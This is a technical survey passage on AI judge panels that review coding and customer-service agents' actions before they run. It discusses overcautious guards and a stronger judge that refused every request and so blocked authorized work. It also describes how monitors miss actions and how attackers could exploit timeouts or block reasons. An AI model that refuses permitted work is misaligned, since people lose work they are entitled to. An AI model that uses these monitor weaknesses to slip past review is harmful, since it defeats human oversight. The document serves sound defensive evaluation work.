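A program can also look up the facts a judge lacks and pass on only the results. A judge scoring an action on a branch needs to know who created the branch, whether the team has merged it, and whether customers' software depends on it, not the full output of every earlier command. The program can get most of this from the server in a fixed form, which leaves less room for hostile text, although an attacker might still control a field such as the branch's name.

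*Think Before You Act* (2026) tests a system of this kind, called JevAct, on customer service agents. Before the agents start work, a language model converts the company's written policy into three things:

- short programs that read the records and check facts such as dates, amounts and counts
- yes-or-no questions for a judge about things that only the conversation can show
- a rule for combining the answers

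When an agent proposes cancelling a customer's flight, a program can check the booking record to see whether the booking is less than 24 hours old, and the judge decides whether the customer asked to cancel. If either finds a problem, the agent receives an explanation and can revise its proposal.

The programs contributed more than the judge. On 50 airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rates were:

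| Checks before each change | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Judge's questions only | 57.1% |
| Programs only | 68.0% |
| Both | 72.0% |

This was a single run, and the last two rows differ by only two tasks. Asking another agent, gpt-oss-120b, to reconsider every change worked as well as the real checks. The figures measure finished tasks, not misses. After two rejected proposals, JevAct runs the agent's next one without checking it, so it is not a strict gate.

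If an authorization rule is a list, such as the folders or records a user may change, a program can enforce it without a judge by blocking changes to anything not on the list. Siu and colleagues calculated that a perfect check of this kind would stop every forbidden action, but the models would still pass only 63 percent of the pairs, because blocking actions can't make an agent carry out a permitted request it has declined.

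A program can look up an owner but not what the user meant. In a sample of 260 changes proposed by JevAct's agents, 101 were incorrect, and 42 of those failed none of the questions drawn from the policy. The questions checked what the company allowed, so they missed these mistakes, which concerned what the customer had asked for.

For the instruction "clean up old branches", a program could sort the matching branches by creator and mark any that contain unmerged work. The gate could then ask the programmer whether to delete only the merged branches they created. The answer would give the agent and every judge the same rule for the rest of the session. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often a gate would have to ask such questions, so the frequency is unknown.

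## Inconsistent grades

Telling the judges what the user permits removes a large source of error, but their grades for the same action can still differ. Suppose a gate asks for a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks anything that scores 60 or more. Any of these problems could put the branch deletion on both sides of that line:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| One judge changes its verdict | A judge scores the deletion 55. Given exactly the same text again, it scores it 65. |
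| Two judges use the scale differently | Both expect the command to destroy a colleague's unmerged work. One scores that 50 and the other 75. |
| Two judges disagree about the facts or the rule | One assumes that the team has merged the branches, and the other assumes that it hasn't. Or they disagree about whether "clean up" covers the shared server. |

Asking a judge to score the same action again helps if its scores vary, but not if it always scores too low, so a developer needs to know which problem a panel has.

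### One judge, several verdicts

The best evidence from a real gate comes from Claude Code. Yang and colleagues recorded its judge's verdicts on 24 out-of-scope actions while the agent was working, and later sent the same requests to the judge twice more. Across the three passes, the judge missed 13, 10 and 16 of the 24 actions (54, 42 and 67 percent). At least six verdicts changed between the passes with 10 and 16 misses, and possibly more, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. If the judge had tossed a coin for each action, the number of misses would typically have been within two or three of 12, so these results vary about as much as coin tosses would. Three passes are too few to show that the verdicts were that random.

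The judges in the other two products were more consistent, but both missed most of the actions every time. Codex's judge missed 78, 77 and 77 of 84 actions, and Qwen Code's missed 28, 25 and 28 of 35.

Repeatability varies a lot between tasks. Shang and colleagues ran three judges three times each on agents' decisions, using the least random output setting. Depending on the judge, the safe-or-unsafe label stayed the same in 94.0 to 98.8 percent of 84 cases. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) tested agents that made compliance decisions themselves. Qwen repeated its decision in all 50 cases, GPT-OSS in 43 and Claude Sonnet in 41. In three cases, GPT-OSS used the same tools in the same order every time but still reached different decisions. Repeatability was much lower in *Rating Roulette* (2025), where models judged chatbots' answers and the most consistent judge gave the same verdict on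 all three runs in only 61.3 percent of cases.

Some of this variation comes from requiring judges to give whole-number grades. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* reran its three judges 30 times on each of three diagnoses. The scores were fairly stable, but this requirement made some runs split evenly between 3 and 4. A judge that alternates between two grades may still have estimated the risk well, but if the gate's threshold lies between them, the gate will allow or block the action more or less at random.

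A model that grades consistently when a request is repeated can still change its grade because of irrelevant details. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), models compared pairs of chatbot answers. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it changed its verdict on 18.9 percent of pairs when the two answers swapped places. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable, at 0.977, but changed its verdict on only 3.5 percent. A developer testing a gate should therefore repeat the same request and also vary irrelevant details, such as the order of the evidence.

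### The same risk on different scales

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a statistical model, the many-facet Rasch model, to separate what a rater sees from how the rater uses the scale. The study concerned ratings of summaries, but the same formula can describe risk grades:

log [P(grade c + 1) / P(grade c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here θ is the action's risk, and ρ is the judge's tendency to avoid high grades. The term δ accounts for risk factors on which high grades are harder to get, and τ_c is the height of the step from grade *c* to the next. Suppose one judge is equally likely to call an action "medium" or "high". For a judge whose ρ is greater by 1, the odds of choosing "high" over "medium" are lower by a factor of about 2.7, so the probability of "high" between those two grades is 27 percent. The formula gives every judge the same steps, so it doesn't fit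 a judge that never uses the top of the scale.

Some people also never give the highest scores. In *FUSE* (2026), three experts in chemical and biological safety scored chatbots' replies. One was consistently stricter than the others, scored in steps of five, and never gave the harmful replies more than 20 points on any part of the scale, while the others went up to 25.

The gap between two AI judges' scores can vary from message to message, so a developer can't always correct it by subtracting a fixed amount. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three models score 3,000 chatbot messages from 0 to 5, with higher scores for safer messages. The messages came from mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. The average score was 4.56 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4.05 from GPT-5.4 mini and 3.67 from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini scored messages from its own model family almost a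 full point higher than the other judges did. It also reported failures in 9.7 percent of the replies to users in crisis, compared with 26.7 percent for GPT and 30.8 percent for Claude.

Smaller open models did worse on the same test. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and Gemma 2 9B often broke the required output format, and only 22, 47 and 56 percent of their answers, respectively, were usable. Two Qwen 3 models and Phi-4 kept to the format but scored nearly everything 4 or 5, and caught at most 2 percent of the failures. Of the seven models, only Gemma 4 26B avoided both problems. A gate that blocks an action when the verdict is missing would block 78 percent of actions if its judge broke the format as often as Llama did.

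Lowering the threshold would not correct for the lenient models' low scores. Across all 3,000 messages, the rank correlation between Qwen3-14B's scores and the three larger judges' average scores was only 0.01. With a lower threshold, Qwen3-14B would therefore flag a nearly random selection of messages.

Models can appear to grade differently because their instructions differ. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, compared judges that labeled chatbots' replies to harmful requests. GLM-5 labeled 14.2 percent of the replies harmful, MiniMax M2 8.6 percent and Claude Sonnet 7.9 percent. However, the models received differently worded instructions, and rewording alone changed Sonnet's rate by up to 24.2 percentage points.

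Judges also differ in how often they choose a middle option. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), judges graded agents' tool calls 0, 0.5 or 1, and GPT-5.4 gave 0.5 to 28.2 percent of them. Counting every 0.5 as correct raised GPT-5.4's score by 11.9 points and changed the ranking of the judges. The same problem arises in a gate when one judge escalates far more readily than another.

### What averaging does to mismatched scores

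Suppose two judges score the branch deletion 20, and a third notices the release branch and scores it 95. The mean is 45, below the threshold of 60, so the command runs. The third judge would have to give a score of 140, which is above the scale's maximum, to raise the mean to 60. In the earlier example with expected losses, one judge's discovery was enough to block the deletion because a loss in hours has no upper limit.

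This also happened in Keeman and Keeman's test. A chatbot stayed warm towards a user in immediate danger of self-harm but did not point the user to help. Gemini gave the reply full marks for handling the crisis. The three judges' average score was above 3, so the reply did not count as a failure, which required a score below 2.5.

Averaging also gives more influence to judges that use more of the scale. In this invented example, judge A keeps its scores between 40 and 60, while judge B uses the whole range:

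| Action | Judge A | Judge B | Mean | Mean with A's scores stretched to 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the release branch | 60 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Delete a test branch | 40 | 70 | 55 | 35 |

Judge A scored the release branch at the top of its range, yet the plain average ranks the test branch as riskier. Across its full range, A can move the mean by 10 points, while B can move it by 50, so B has five times the weight even though the average counts their scores equally.

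Two judges' scores can be highly correlated even if one judge consistently scores lower than the other. *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety test for robots and other embodied agents, had two models rate hazards from 1 to 10, then averaged their ratings and divided the averages into four severity levels. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94, meaning that the models put the hazards in nearly the same order. If one model had scored everything two points lower, the rank correlation would have been the same, but every average would have fallen by a point and some hazards would have dropped a level.

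*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compared judges of different sizes in audits of AI models' safety. The smallest judge graded 44 percent of the cases that the largest had graded "critical" or "high" as "low" or "pass". Two of the larger judges did so in about 10 percent of those cases. Even the largest judge downgraded about 4 percent of its own serious cases when the audits ran again.

### Different readings of the same case

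Judges using the same scale can still disagree about what an action would do. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) studied models that rate software vulnerabilities with CVSS, an industry formula that turns ratings of several factors into a score from 0 to 10. One report omitted who calls the vulnerable function, so it was unclear how an attacker could reach it. Some models' ratings relied on a different assumption about this than the official rating did. In the study's worked example, changing one factor moved the score by up to 1.4 points, which can be enough to change the severity level.

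In another case, a model scored a flaw 6.1 after inferring that an attacker could take over accounts, though the reporter had never claimed this. When the model had to separate the reporter's claims from the observed effects, it scored the flaw 4.2. Similarly, a gate could require its judges to list which facts they found in the record and which they assumed. If two judges' scores then differ only because one assumed that a backup exists, a program can check for the backup.

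Disagreements about a rule are harder to settle, because the rule itself may be unclear. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested a judge on 100 complete sessions of agents doing penetration testing, which five human experts had also labeled. The experts were unanimous on 68 sessions, and the judge gave the same label on 67 of those. The judge flagged nine sessions that most of the experts did not, but eight of those had also been flagged by one or two experts. When experts split like this, the developer should clarify the rule before assuming the judge is wrong.

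### What agreement figures mean

Raw agreement, the share of cases in which judges give the same verdict, combines the effects of all these problems. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) used three models to label 275,966 answers that language models gave to harmful requests and multiple-choice questions. All three gave the same label on only 22.4 percent of the answers, while three coin tosses would match 25 percent of the time. The agreement rates for each pair imply that two judges outvoted the third on about 71 percent and that all three differed on about 6 percent.

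The largest and smallest judges, from the Qwen and Gemma families, agreed only 36.2 percent of the time. They seem to have understood the labels differently rather than disagreed at random, though the published rates aren't enough to confirm this. Using one judge's labels instead of the majority's could reverse the finding on whether a safety patch had made the models safer. The smallest judge had only 4 billion parameters, so a panel of leading models would probably agree more.

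When dangers are rare, raw agreement misleads in the other direction. Suppose two judges assess 1,000 actions. Each flags 20, but only 5 of those are the same:

| | Judge B flags | Judge B allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Judge A allows | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 970 actions, or 97 percent. But two judges that each flagged 20 actions at random would agree almost as often:

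expected agreement = 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the judges achieved:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.23

Nearly all of the 97 percent agreement comes from ordinary actions that no judge flagged. The judges agreed on 5 of the 35 actions that at least one of them flagged.

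*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared models that labeled chatbots' replies in several languages. Gemma's safety labels matched the other judges' labels 84.6 percent of the time on average, but its average kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.02. Claude Haiku matched the others 44.9 percent of the time because it often labeled replies unsafe when the others labeled them safe.

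*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared AI judges with people on violations by coding agents. Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.85 for violations in reading files, but −0.01 for damage to the system's configuration and −0.02 for using up its resources. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes most of the negative scores to the rarity of these violations, since a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply even when raw agreement is high. That explanation is right, but a gate exists to catch those rare violations, so a kappa near zero on a handful of them is a reason to collect more examples rather than go back to raw agreement.

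Some researchers prefer measures that are less affected by rarity. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports one called PABAK, which is twice the raw agreement, minus 1. For the two judges in the table, PABAK is 0.94. It suits questions where both answers matter equally, but for a gate it doesn't show how seldom the judges flag the same action.

Kappa measures agreement, so judges can have a perfect kappa and still be wrong. If two judges flag the same 20 of 1,000 actions, kappa is 1, even if all 20 dangerous actions are among the 980 that both allowed. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) found a milder version of this problem when three leading models graded the severity of agents' actions from finished records. Their agreement was 0.91 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles more than two judges and ordered grades. Yet when an agent sent something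 outside the system and a later step made the harm worse, all three judges gave level 4 instead of the correct level 6, every time. They had graded the worst single action and overlooked the escalation.

### Making the grades more consistent

The most direct remedy for mismatched scales is an anchored rubric, which ties each grade to a description or an example. A score of 80 could mean that the action permanently destroys someone else's work. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of answers to unsolved biomedical questions, replaced loose scoring with a fixed checklist for each question, and the rank correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82. The comparison did not include human experts, so it doesn't show whether the scores also became more accurate.

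A rubric can also lead every model on a panel to make the same mistake. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), three Claude models checked written reports. With six handwritten checks, they passed between 95.8 and 100 percent of the correct reports, but with an automatically generated checklist they passed at most 4.2 percent. The models agreed closely both times, so the difference came from the checklist. A report had to pass every check, so each added check gave it another chance to fail, much like adding a judge with a veto. Without a checklist, all three models passed every correct report, but they also passed between 75 and 100 percent of the reports that had left out a finding.

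*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that typical examples in a rubric bring models' ratings closer to people's, while too much complexity moves them further away. The rubric's wording also affects the scores that safety judges give.

Yes-or-no questions avoid some disagreements about scale. "Did someone other than the user create this branch?" is easier to answer consistently than "How risky is this from 0 to 100?" In Keeman and Keeman's study, the three judges agreed on whether a user was in crisis for 93.2 percent of the messages, with an alpha of 0.80, compared with 0.24 for their scores of the chatbot's empathy. But judges can still differ in how much evidence they need before answering yes, as these three did when they reported a crisis in 10.7, 12.0 and 16.2 percent of the messages.

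Yes-or-no questions also force the judge to guess when a fact is missing. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, therefore lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a question. It also asks each question in a separate call, so one answer is less likely to influence the next. In a gate, "cannot assess" could trigger a lookup or a question to the user. The answers don't measure how bad the harm would be, so the developer still has to decide how serious each "yes" is.

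Repeated sampling helps when one judge gives inconsistent verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had models compare chatbots' answers on 29 tasks. On average, it took 11 votes for the majority to have a 95 percent chance of matching the verdict from 50 votes. That is a lot of computation for one command. As with larger panels, more votes also don't help with an action that the judge usually gets wrong. Asking two or three times and escalating if the answers differ takes less computation.

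A judge can also compare two cases instead of scoring each one on a scale. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained agents by having a judge pick the safer of two complete attempts at a task. This needs no detailed rubric, and it can rank two attempts that a coarse label would treat as equal. A gate has only one proposed action, so it would have to compare that action with stored examples of known risk. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that judges often pick a winner even when their own scores barely differ, so a forced comparison can exaggerate a small gap.

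Per-judge calibration corrects a judge's scores after it has given them. In the hospital study, the judges scored AI diagnoses about one point lower than human experts did on a 1-to-5 scale. The researchers used 330 expert scores to fit a separate curve for each judge and type of score. They used isotonic regression, which allows any curve that never turns downward, so a higher raw score can't become a lower calibrated one. This removed the average gap and brought the judges' scores closer together.

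Calibration cannot add information that the scores lack. If a judge gives both a harmless deletion and a disastrous one a score of 3, both get the same calibrated score, and a judge like Qwen3-14B would still be useless. In the hospital study, calibration also pushed the scores closer together near the top of the scale, which reduced the gap between the best and worst results from 29 to 13 percent. A gate would need far more than 330 labeled examples, because so few ordinary actions are dangerous.

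Human experts may not be a consistent standard for calibration either. The hospital study had a second panel of experts score 30 of the AI diagnoses again. Like the AI judges, this panel saw the first panel's reference diagnosis but not the patient's records. The table shows the rank correlation with the first panel's scores:

| What they scored | AI judges | Second human panel |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 |
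| List of alternative diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The AI judges matched the first panel better on all four. But there were only 30 cases, so the second panel's 0.40 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.66. On a weighted version of kappa, which also counts differences in strictness, the two were nearly equal for patient safety, at 0.33 and 0.32. The judges also had an expert's answer for comparison, which a gate does not have. Still, inconsistency alone is a weak reason to prefer human reviewers. A developer who calibrates judges on one expert's scores may also be copying that expert's habits.

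## Blocking too much

A developer who can't make the judges' grades consistent may lower the threshold to be safe, or let any one judge block an action. The panel then catches more dangerous actions, but it also blocks more acceptable ones, which are far more common. Users may switch the panel off if it interrupts the agent too often.

### Most blocks hit acceptable actions

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 50 of them are dangerous, which is a quarter of the rate in the earlier examples. The three judges are the same as before, each missing 20 percent of dangerous actions and blocking 5 percent of acceptable ones. If *d* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate, then

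share of blocks that are correct = d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f]

| Panel | Dangerous actions caught, of 50 | Acceptable actions blocked, of 9,950 | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40 | 498 | 7% |
| Veto, independent errors | 50 | 1,419 | 3% |
| Majority, independent errors | 45 | 72 | 38% |
| Veto, 40 percent shared draws | 46 | 1,050 | 4% |
| Majority, 40 percent shared draws | 43 | 242 | 15% |

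The single judge correctly allows 95 percent of acceptable actions, yet 93 percent of the actions it blocks are acceptable. Under the veto rule, 97 percent of blocked actions are acceptable.

Shared errors raise the number of dangerous actions that get past the veto rule from 0.4 to 4.2, but reduce false blocks by only about a quarter. On the 40 percent of actions where one verdict counts for all three judges, the panel misses dangerous actions and blocks acceptable ones as often as a single judge does. On the other 60 percent, a false alarm from any one judge is still enough to block an action. If the judges agreed on everything, the panel would perform the same as a single judge and still block 498 acceptable actions. With or without shared errors, the veto panel blocks about 96 more acceptable actions than a single judge for each extra dangerous one it catches.

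Real judges could do worse than this, because they may overlap more in the dangerous actions they miss than in the acceptable actions they flag. If judges tend to miss the same dangerous actions but raise false alarms independently, the veto panel catches 46 dangerous actions and still blocks 1,419 acceptable ones.

At this lower danger rate, if the models' errors are independent, switching from a majority vote to the veto rule adds about 281 false blocks for each additional dangerous action caught. At 15 minutes each, those take about 70 hours of the programmer's time. Preventing the loss of a colleague's 40 hours of work no longer justifies the veto rule, though preventing the loss of the release branch still does.

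### Danger signs without context

Judges often block an action because it looks like a dangerous one. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check agents' actions before they run and to review finished sessions. They sorted the model's 307 false alarms by cause. Ordinary uses of sensitive tools accounted for 43.6 percent. In another 25.7 percent, the session contained something suspicious but the agent had handled it safely, and in 20.8 percent the model had mistaken clumsy work, such as inefficient planning, for a safety risk.

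Zheng and colleagues also compared four other models, and the differences between them were huge:

| Model | Unsafe cases missed | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 1.2% | 73.5% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 3.6% | 57.7% |
| TS-Guard | 25.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 77.8% | 1.1% |

The first three are built to guard agents, and the last is a general model. If any member of a panel can veto an action, the panel blocks at least as many acceptable actions as the member that blocks the most. Such a panel with AgentDoG on it would flag at least 73.5 percent of these safe cases, however good the other judges were.

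Considering an action's context can reduce this kind of error. *Parallax* (2026) tested a gate on 50 ordinary development actions, such as installing packages, sending email and writing files. The gate blocked 18 of the 50 when a classifier checked every type of action, and none when the types that the classifier often got wrong went to a language model that looked at the context. The sample is small, and some of the 18 blocks occurred because the language model gave different verdicts on different runs.

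Raising the threshold is a cruder fix. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examined guards that look for signs that outside text, such as a web page, has influenced an agent's action. Such a guard can flag an action the user authorized if the outside text conflicts with the user's request. When the threshold was high enough to avoid all false alarms in the test, the guard missed 75 percent of unauthorized actions with a Llama model and 62.5 percent with a Gemma model.

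Models that screen text show a similar spread. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, models' reasoning and final replies, but not on agents' actions. The ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 flagged safe text much more often than they missed unsafe text. Six others, including WildGuard and LlamaGuard-4, had the opposite problem. In one false alarm, OpenAI's Safeguard model treated a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice.

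The most balanced model on final replies, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.6 percent of the unsafe ones and flagged 14.8 percent of the safe ones. About 83 percent of its flags were correct in this test, where 45 percent of the replies were unsafe. If it had the same error rates on 10,000 actions, 50 of them dangerous, only about 3 percent of its flags would be correct. A test with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases can therefore make a guard model look far more usable than it would be for screening actions before they run.

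### Instructions to lean toward blocking

Developers sometimes ask judges to be cautious. Anthropic instructs the quick first step of its gate to lean toward blocking, which works because the slower second step clears most of the false alarms. A panel with a veto rule has no second step to clear them. If three judges each blocked 8.5 percent of acceptable actions, as Anthropic's first step did, and their errors were independent, a veto panel would block 23 percent of them, compared with 2 percent for a majority panel. A developer who wants caution should therefore build it into either the judges' instructions or the combination rule, not both.

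### Refusals and timeouts counted as blocks

A judge that gives no verdict can also cause a block. Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge in Claude Code. Opus refused all 197 requests that reached the second step, and Claude Code counts a refusal as a block. The number of missed out-of-scope actions fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but false blocks rose from 23 to 134 of the 224 authorized actions from the prompt-injection tasks, or from 10 to 60 percent.

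The stronger model judged nothing at the second step, although its miss rate alone made it look like a much better judge. Yang and colleagues also ran Opus in a common test procedure with one field of the second-step request renamed, which suggests that the refusals were related to the request's format.

Products treat missing verdicts differently. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code blocks an action if the judge refuses or returns an answer the software can't read. The user gets no notification, and the action does not appear in the list of recent blocks. Claude Code also denies an action when a check on Anthropic's servers times out. OpenAI's Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe.

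Each judge added to a panel is another that may fail to answer. If each of three judges independently gives no verdict 1 percent of the time, and one missing verdict is enough to block, the panel blocks 297 of every 10,000 actions for that reason alone, about six times the number of dangerous actions. Ignoring missing verdicts would avoid those blocks, but it would let an attacker remove a judge from the panel by making it time out. Retrying the judge once and escalating if it fails again is a reasonable compromise. The developer should also report missing verdicts separately, so that they do not make a judge look more careful than it is.

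### What an approval rate can and can't show

OpenAI's figures for Auto-review, published in April 2026, differ sharply from the veto panel's. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, the judge reviewed 720 and denied 7. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of the requests it reviewed in a sample of internal traffic from March. It also denied 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which an overeager agent transferred data, weakened security or did something irreversible. More powerful models were better at detecting risk and user intent. These results come from one judge, then GPT-5.4 with little reasoning.

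An approval rate of 99.1 percent doesn't reveal how many of the denials were mistakes. Out of 10,000 requests, the judge would deny 90, and very different situations could produce that number:

| Dangerous requests | Caught | Missed | Acceptable requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 900 | 90 | 810 | 0 |

In the first row every denial is wrong, and in the last row the judge approves 90 percent of the dangerous requests. The approval rate does limit the false-block rate, which can't be much above 0.9 percent as long as dangerous requests are rare. That would be a good result. But a judge that approved everything would have the highest approval rate and would stop no dangerous requests.

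Trębacz and colleagues measured approvals on requests that users had approved. A denial of one of these requests could still be correct, because people approve nearly everything, including most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

OpenAI also reports an approval rate of 99.93 percent across all actions. That figure depends mostly on the sandbox, because the large majority of actions never went to a judge.

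A gate can also score well on a test by blocking too much. On MonitoringBench, Auto-review caught 96.1 percent of harmful sessions, but a session counted as caught if the judge would have denied any action in it. A veto panel that blocks 14.3 percent of acceptable actions would block at least one action in 95 percent of sessions containing 20 acceptable actions, so it could do well on such a test without recognizing anything harmful.

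Denial rates at customer companies are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the judge is useful without slowing legitimate work. But if a judge wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of actions, as Anthropic's did in its own test, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one false block. The denials at Gusto could therefore be mostly correct or mostly mistaken.

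To measure false blocks, someone has to check what the gate blocked. *TACT-Bench* (2026) did this in 1,242 agent sessions without an attack. One of its guards, Policy-Guard, blocked at least one action in 24.7 percent of them:

| What Policy-Guard blocked | Actions |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions | 52 |
| Authorized actions that it later allowed | 175 |
| Authorized actions that it never allowed | 147 |

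The 175 delayed actions mostly added an extra step, such as asking the user to confirm. The other 147 did more harm. They occurred in 101 sessions, and the agent failed its task in 100 of those. Another guard, Tool-Guard, blocked actions in only 2.6 percent of sessions, and every action it blocked was unauthorized. So a block isn't necessarily a mistake, even in a session with no attacker.

### Users who switch the gate off

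People who find a gate too disruptive can get around it. In Anthropic's usage data from June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that automatically allowed some shell commands. Most of these rules were very broad, for example allowing every Python command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Trębacz and colleagues saw the same habits at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another Codex session without any checks.

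These users were mainly avoiding prompts for their own approval, not false blocks by an AI judge. But both interrupt the work, so a judge that blocks too much would probably lead some users to the same workarounds. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but users can switch out of it.

Workarounds can cancel out the benefit of a stricter panel. With independent errors, the veto panel catches 99.2 percent of dangerous actions and the majority panel catches 89.6 percent. If a quarter of sessions bypassed the veto panel and danger was equally common in all sessions, it would catch only 74 percent of dangerous actions. The veto panel loses its advantage once the share of sessions that bypass it is about 10 percentage points higher than the share that bypass the majority panel. With the shared errors in the earlier table, a gap of about 6 points is enough.

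### Exempting safe actions

The most effective way to reduce false blocks is to send fewer acceptable actions to the judges. Suppose a sandbox handles 9,280 of the 10,000 actions, as in OpenAI's snapshot, and all 50 dangerous actions are among the 720 that reach the veto panel. The panel still catches about 50, but it blocks 96 acceptable actions instead of 1,419. About a third of its blocks are correct, up from 3 percent.

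This only works if the exempt actions are safe. If 10 of the 50 dangerous actions run inside the sandbox without review, the panel catches 40 overall, no more than a single judge that checks everything.

When too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises developers to adjust the sandbox rather than teach the judge to approve them. For example, a developer can let the agent write to one more folder, or allow the exact command that runs a project's tests. Narrow exemptions like these keep harmless actions out of review, whereas allowing all Python commands would also let harmful actions bypass it.

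### Helping the agent recover

A false block matters less if the agent can finish the task another way. Codex gives the agent the judge's reason and tells it to find a safer approach or ask the user. In OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. Anthropic similarly expects most false blocks to require a single retry.

Some blocks are easy to fix. Claude Code blocks a command that deletes a whole folder if the folder's name is stored in a variable whose value the judge can't see. The agent can then repeat the command with the path written in full. In the branch example, a useful reason for the block would be that the pattern may match other people's branches. The agent could then list the branches the programmer created and propose deleting only those.

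If the agent recovers from half of all false blocks without the user's help, a false block wastes an average of 7.5 minutes instead of 15. The 281 extra false blocks for each extra catch then take 35 hours instead of 70. That is less than the 40 hours of a colleague's work that the catch would save, so the veto rule is justified again. OpenAI's recovery figure covers all denials, though, so the rate for false blocks alone could be higher or lower.

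Giving reasons is also risky, because an agent under an attacker's control could use them to disguise its next attempt. In tests with working agents, Zheng and colleagues told the agent to reconsider but did not show it the judge's reasoning. In most sessions, Claude Code gives only the name of the rule the action broke, such as "Data Exfiltration". This gives an attacker less information, but it also gives an honest agent less guidance.

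The limits on repeated denials in Claude Code and Codex also stop a judge from blocking good work indefinitely, but a panel that blocks too much can reach those limits on harmless work. After 20 blocks in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, which brings back the prompts that the panel was supposed to replace. If all the actions were acceptable, a single judge with a 5 percent false-block rate would take about 400 checks to reach that limit, while the veto panel would take about 140. Codex ends the agent's turn after 10 denials in 50 reviews, and the veto panel has about a one in six chance of reaching that limit in any 50 acceptable actions.

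### Testing with and without a safe path

A good test of a gate has to penalize both missing danger and blocking everything. AURA-Eval, by Shang and colleagues, tests agents this way with pairs of scenarios that share the same underlying goal. In one version, the agent can do what the user asked without causing the harm in question. In the other, any action that fulfills the request would cause that harm, so the agent should refuse, ask, or suggest something else.

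Leading models acted unsafely in 5 to 7 percent of cases when a safe path existed and in 27 to 40 percent when there was none. They rarely refused when a safe path existed, and when none did, they most often proposed an alternative. Models with extra safety training refused more often than other open models even when they could have completed the task safely. A low refusal rate did not guarantee good judgment, since Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3 32B seldom refused but often carried out requests that had no safe path.

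The test covers agents rather than judges, but a developer could adapt it by running an agent and its gate together on each pair. The gate would pass a pair only if the agent finished the task in the version with a safe path and the gate prevented the harm in the other. A gate that blocked everything or allowed everything would pass no pairs, and one that made a single random decision for each version would pass at most 25 percent. The test should also record how long the agent took, because a gate that blocks three good attempts before allowing the fourth is still disruptive.

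Matched examples can also help train a judge. Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard on sessions that were identical up to a risky step and then continued either safely or unsafely, along with ordinary tasks that used the same tools. They also gave more weight during training to whichever kind of case, safe or unsafe, the model was getting wrong more often. Compared with the same training without that weighting, agents guarded by the model completed more of their ordinary tasks, and slightly more attacks succeeded:

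| Test | Tasks completed, before | Tasks completed, after | Attacks that succeeded, before | Attacks that succeeded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 85.3% | 90.7% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| AgentDyn | 60.0% | 66.7% | 9.0% | 9.3% |

This training made a good tradeoff between the two kinds of error, whereas stating what the user permits reduced both in Yang and colleagues' tests. StepGuard did less well on AgentHarm, which includes both openly malicious and harmless tasks. It cut the agent's score on malicious tasks from 22.8 to 3.4, but it also cut the completion rate on harmless ones from 70.9 to 52.8 percent.
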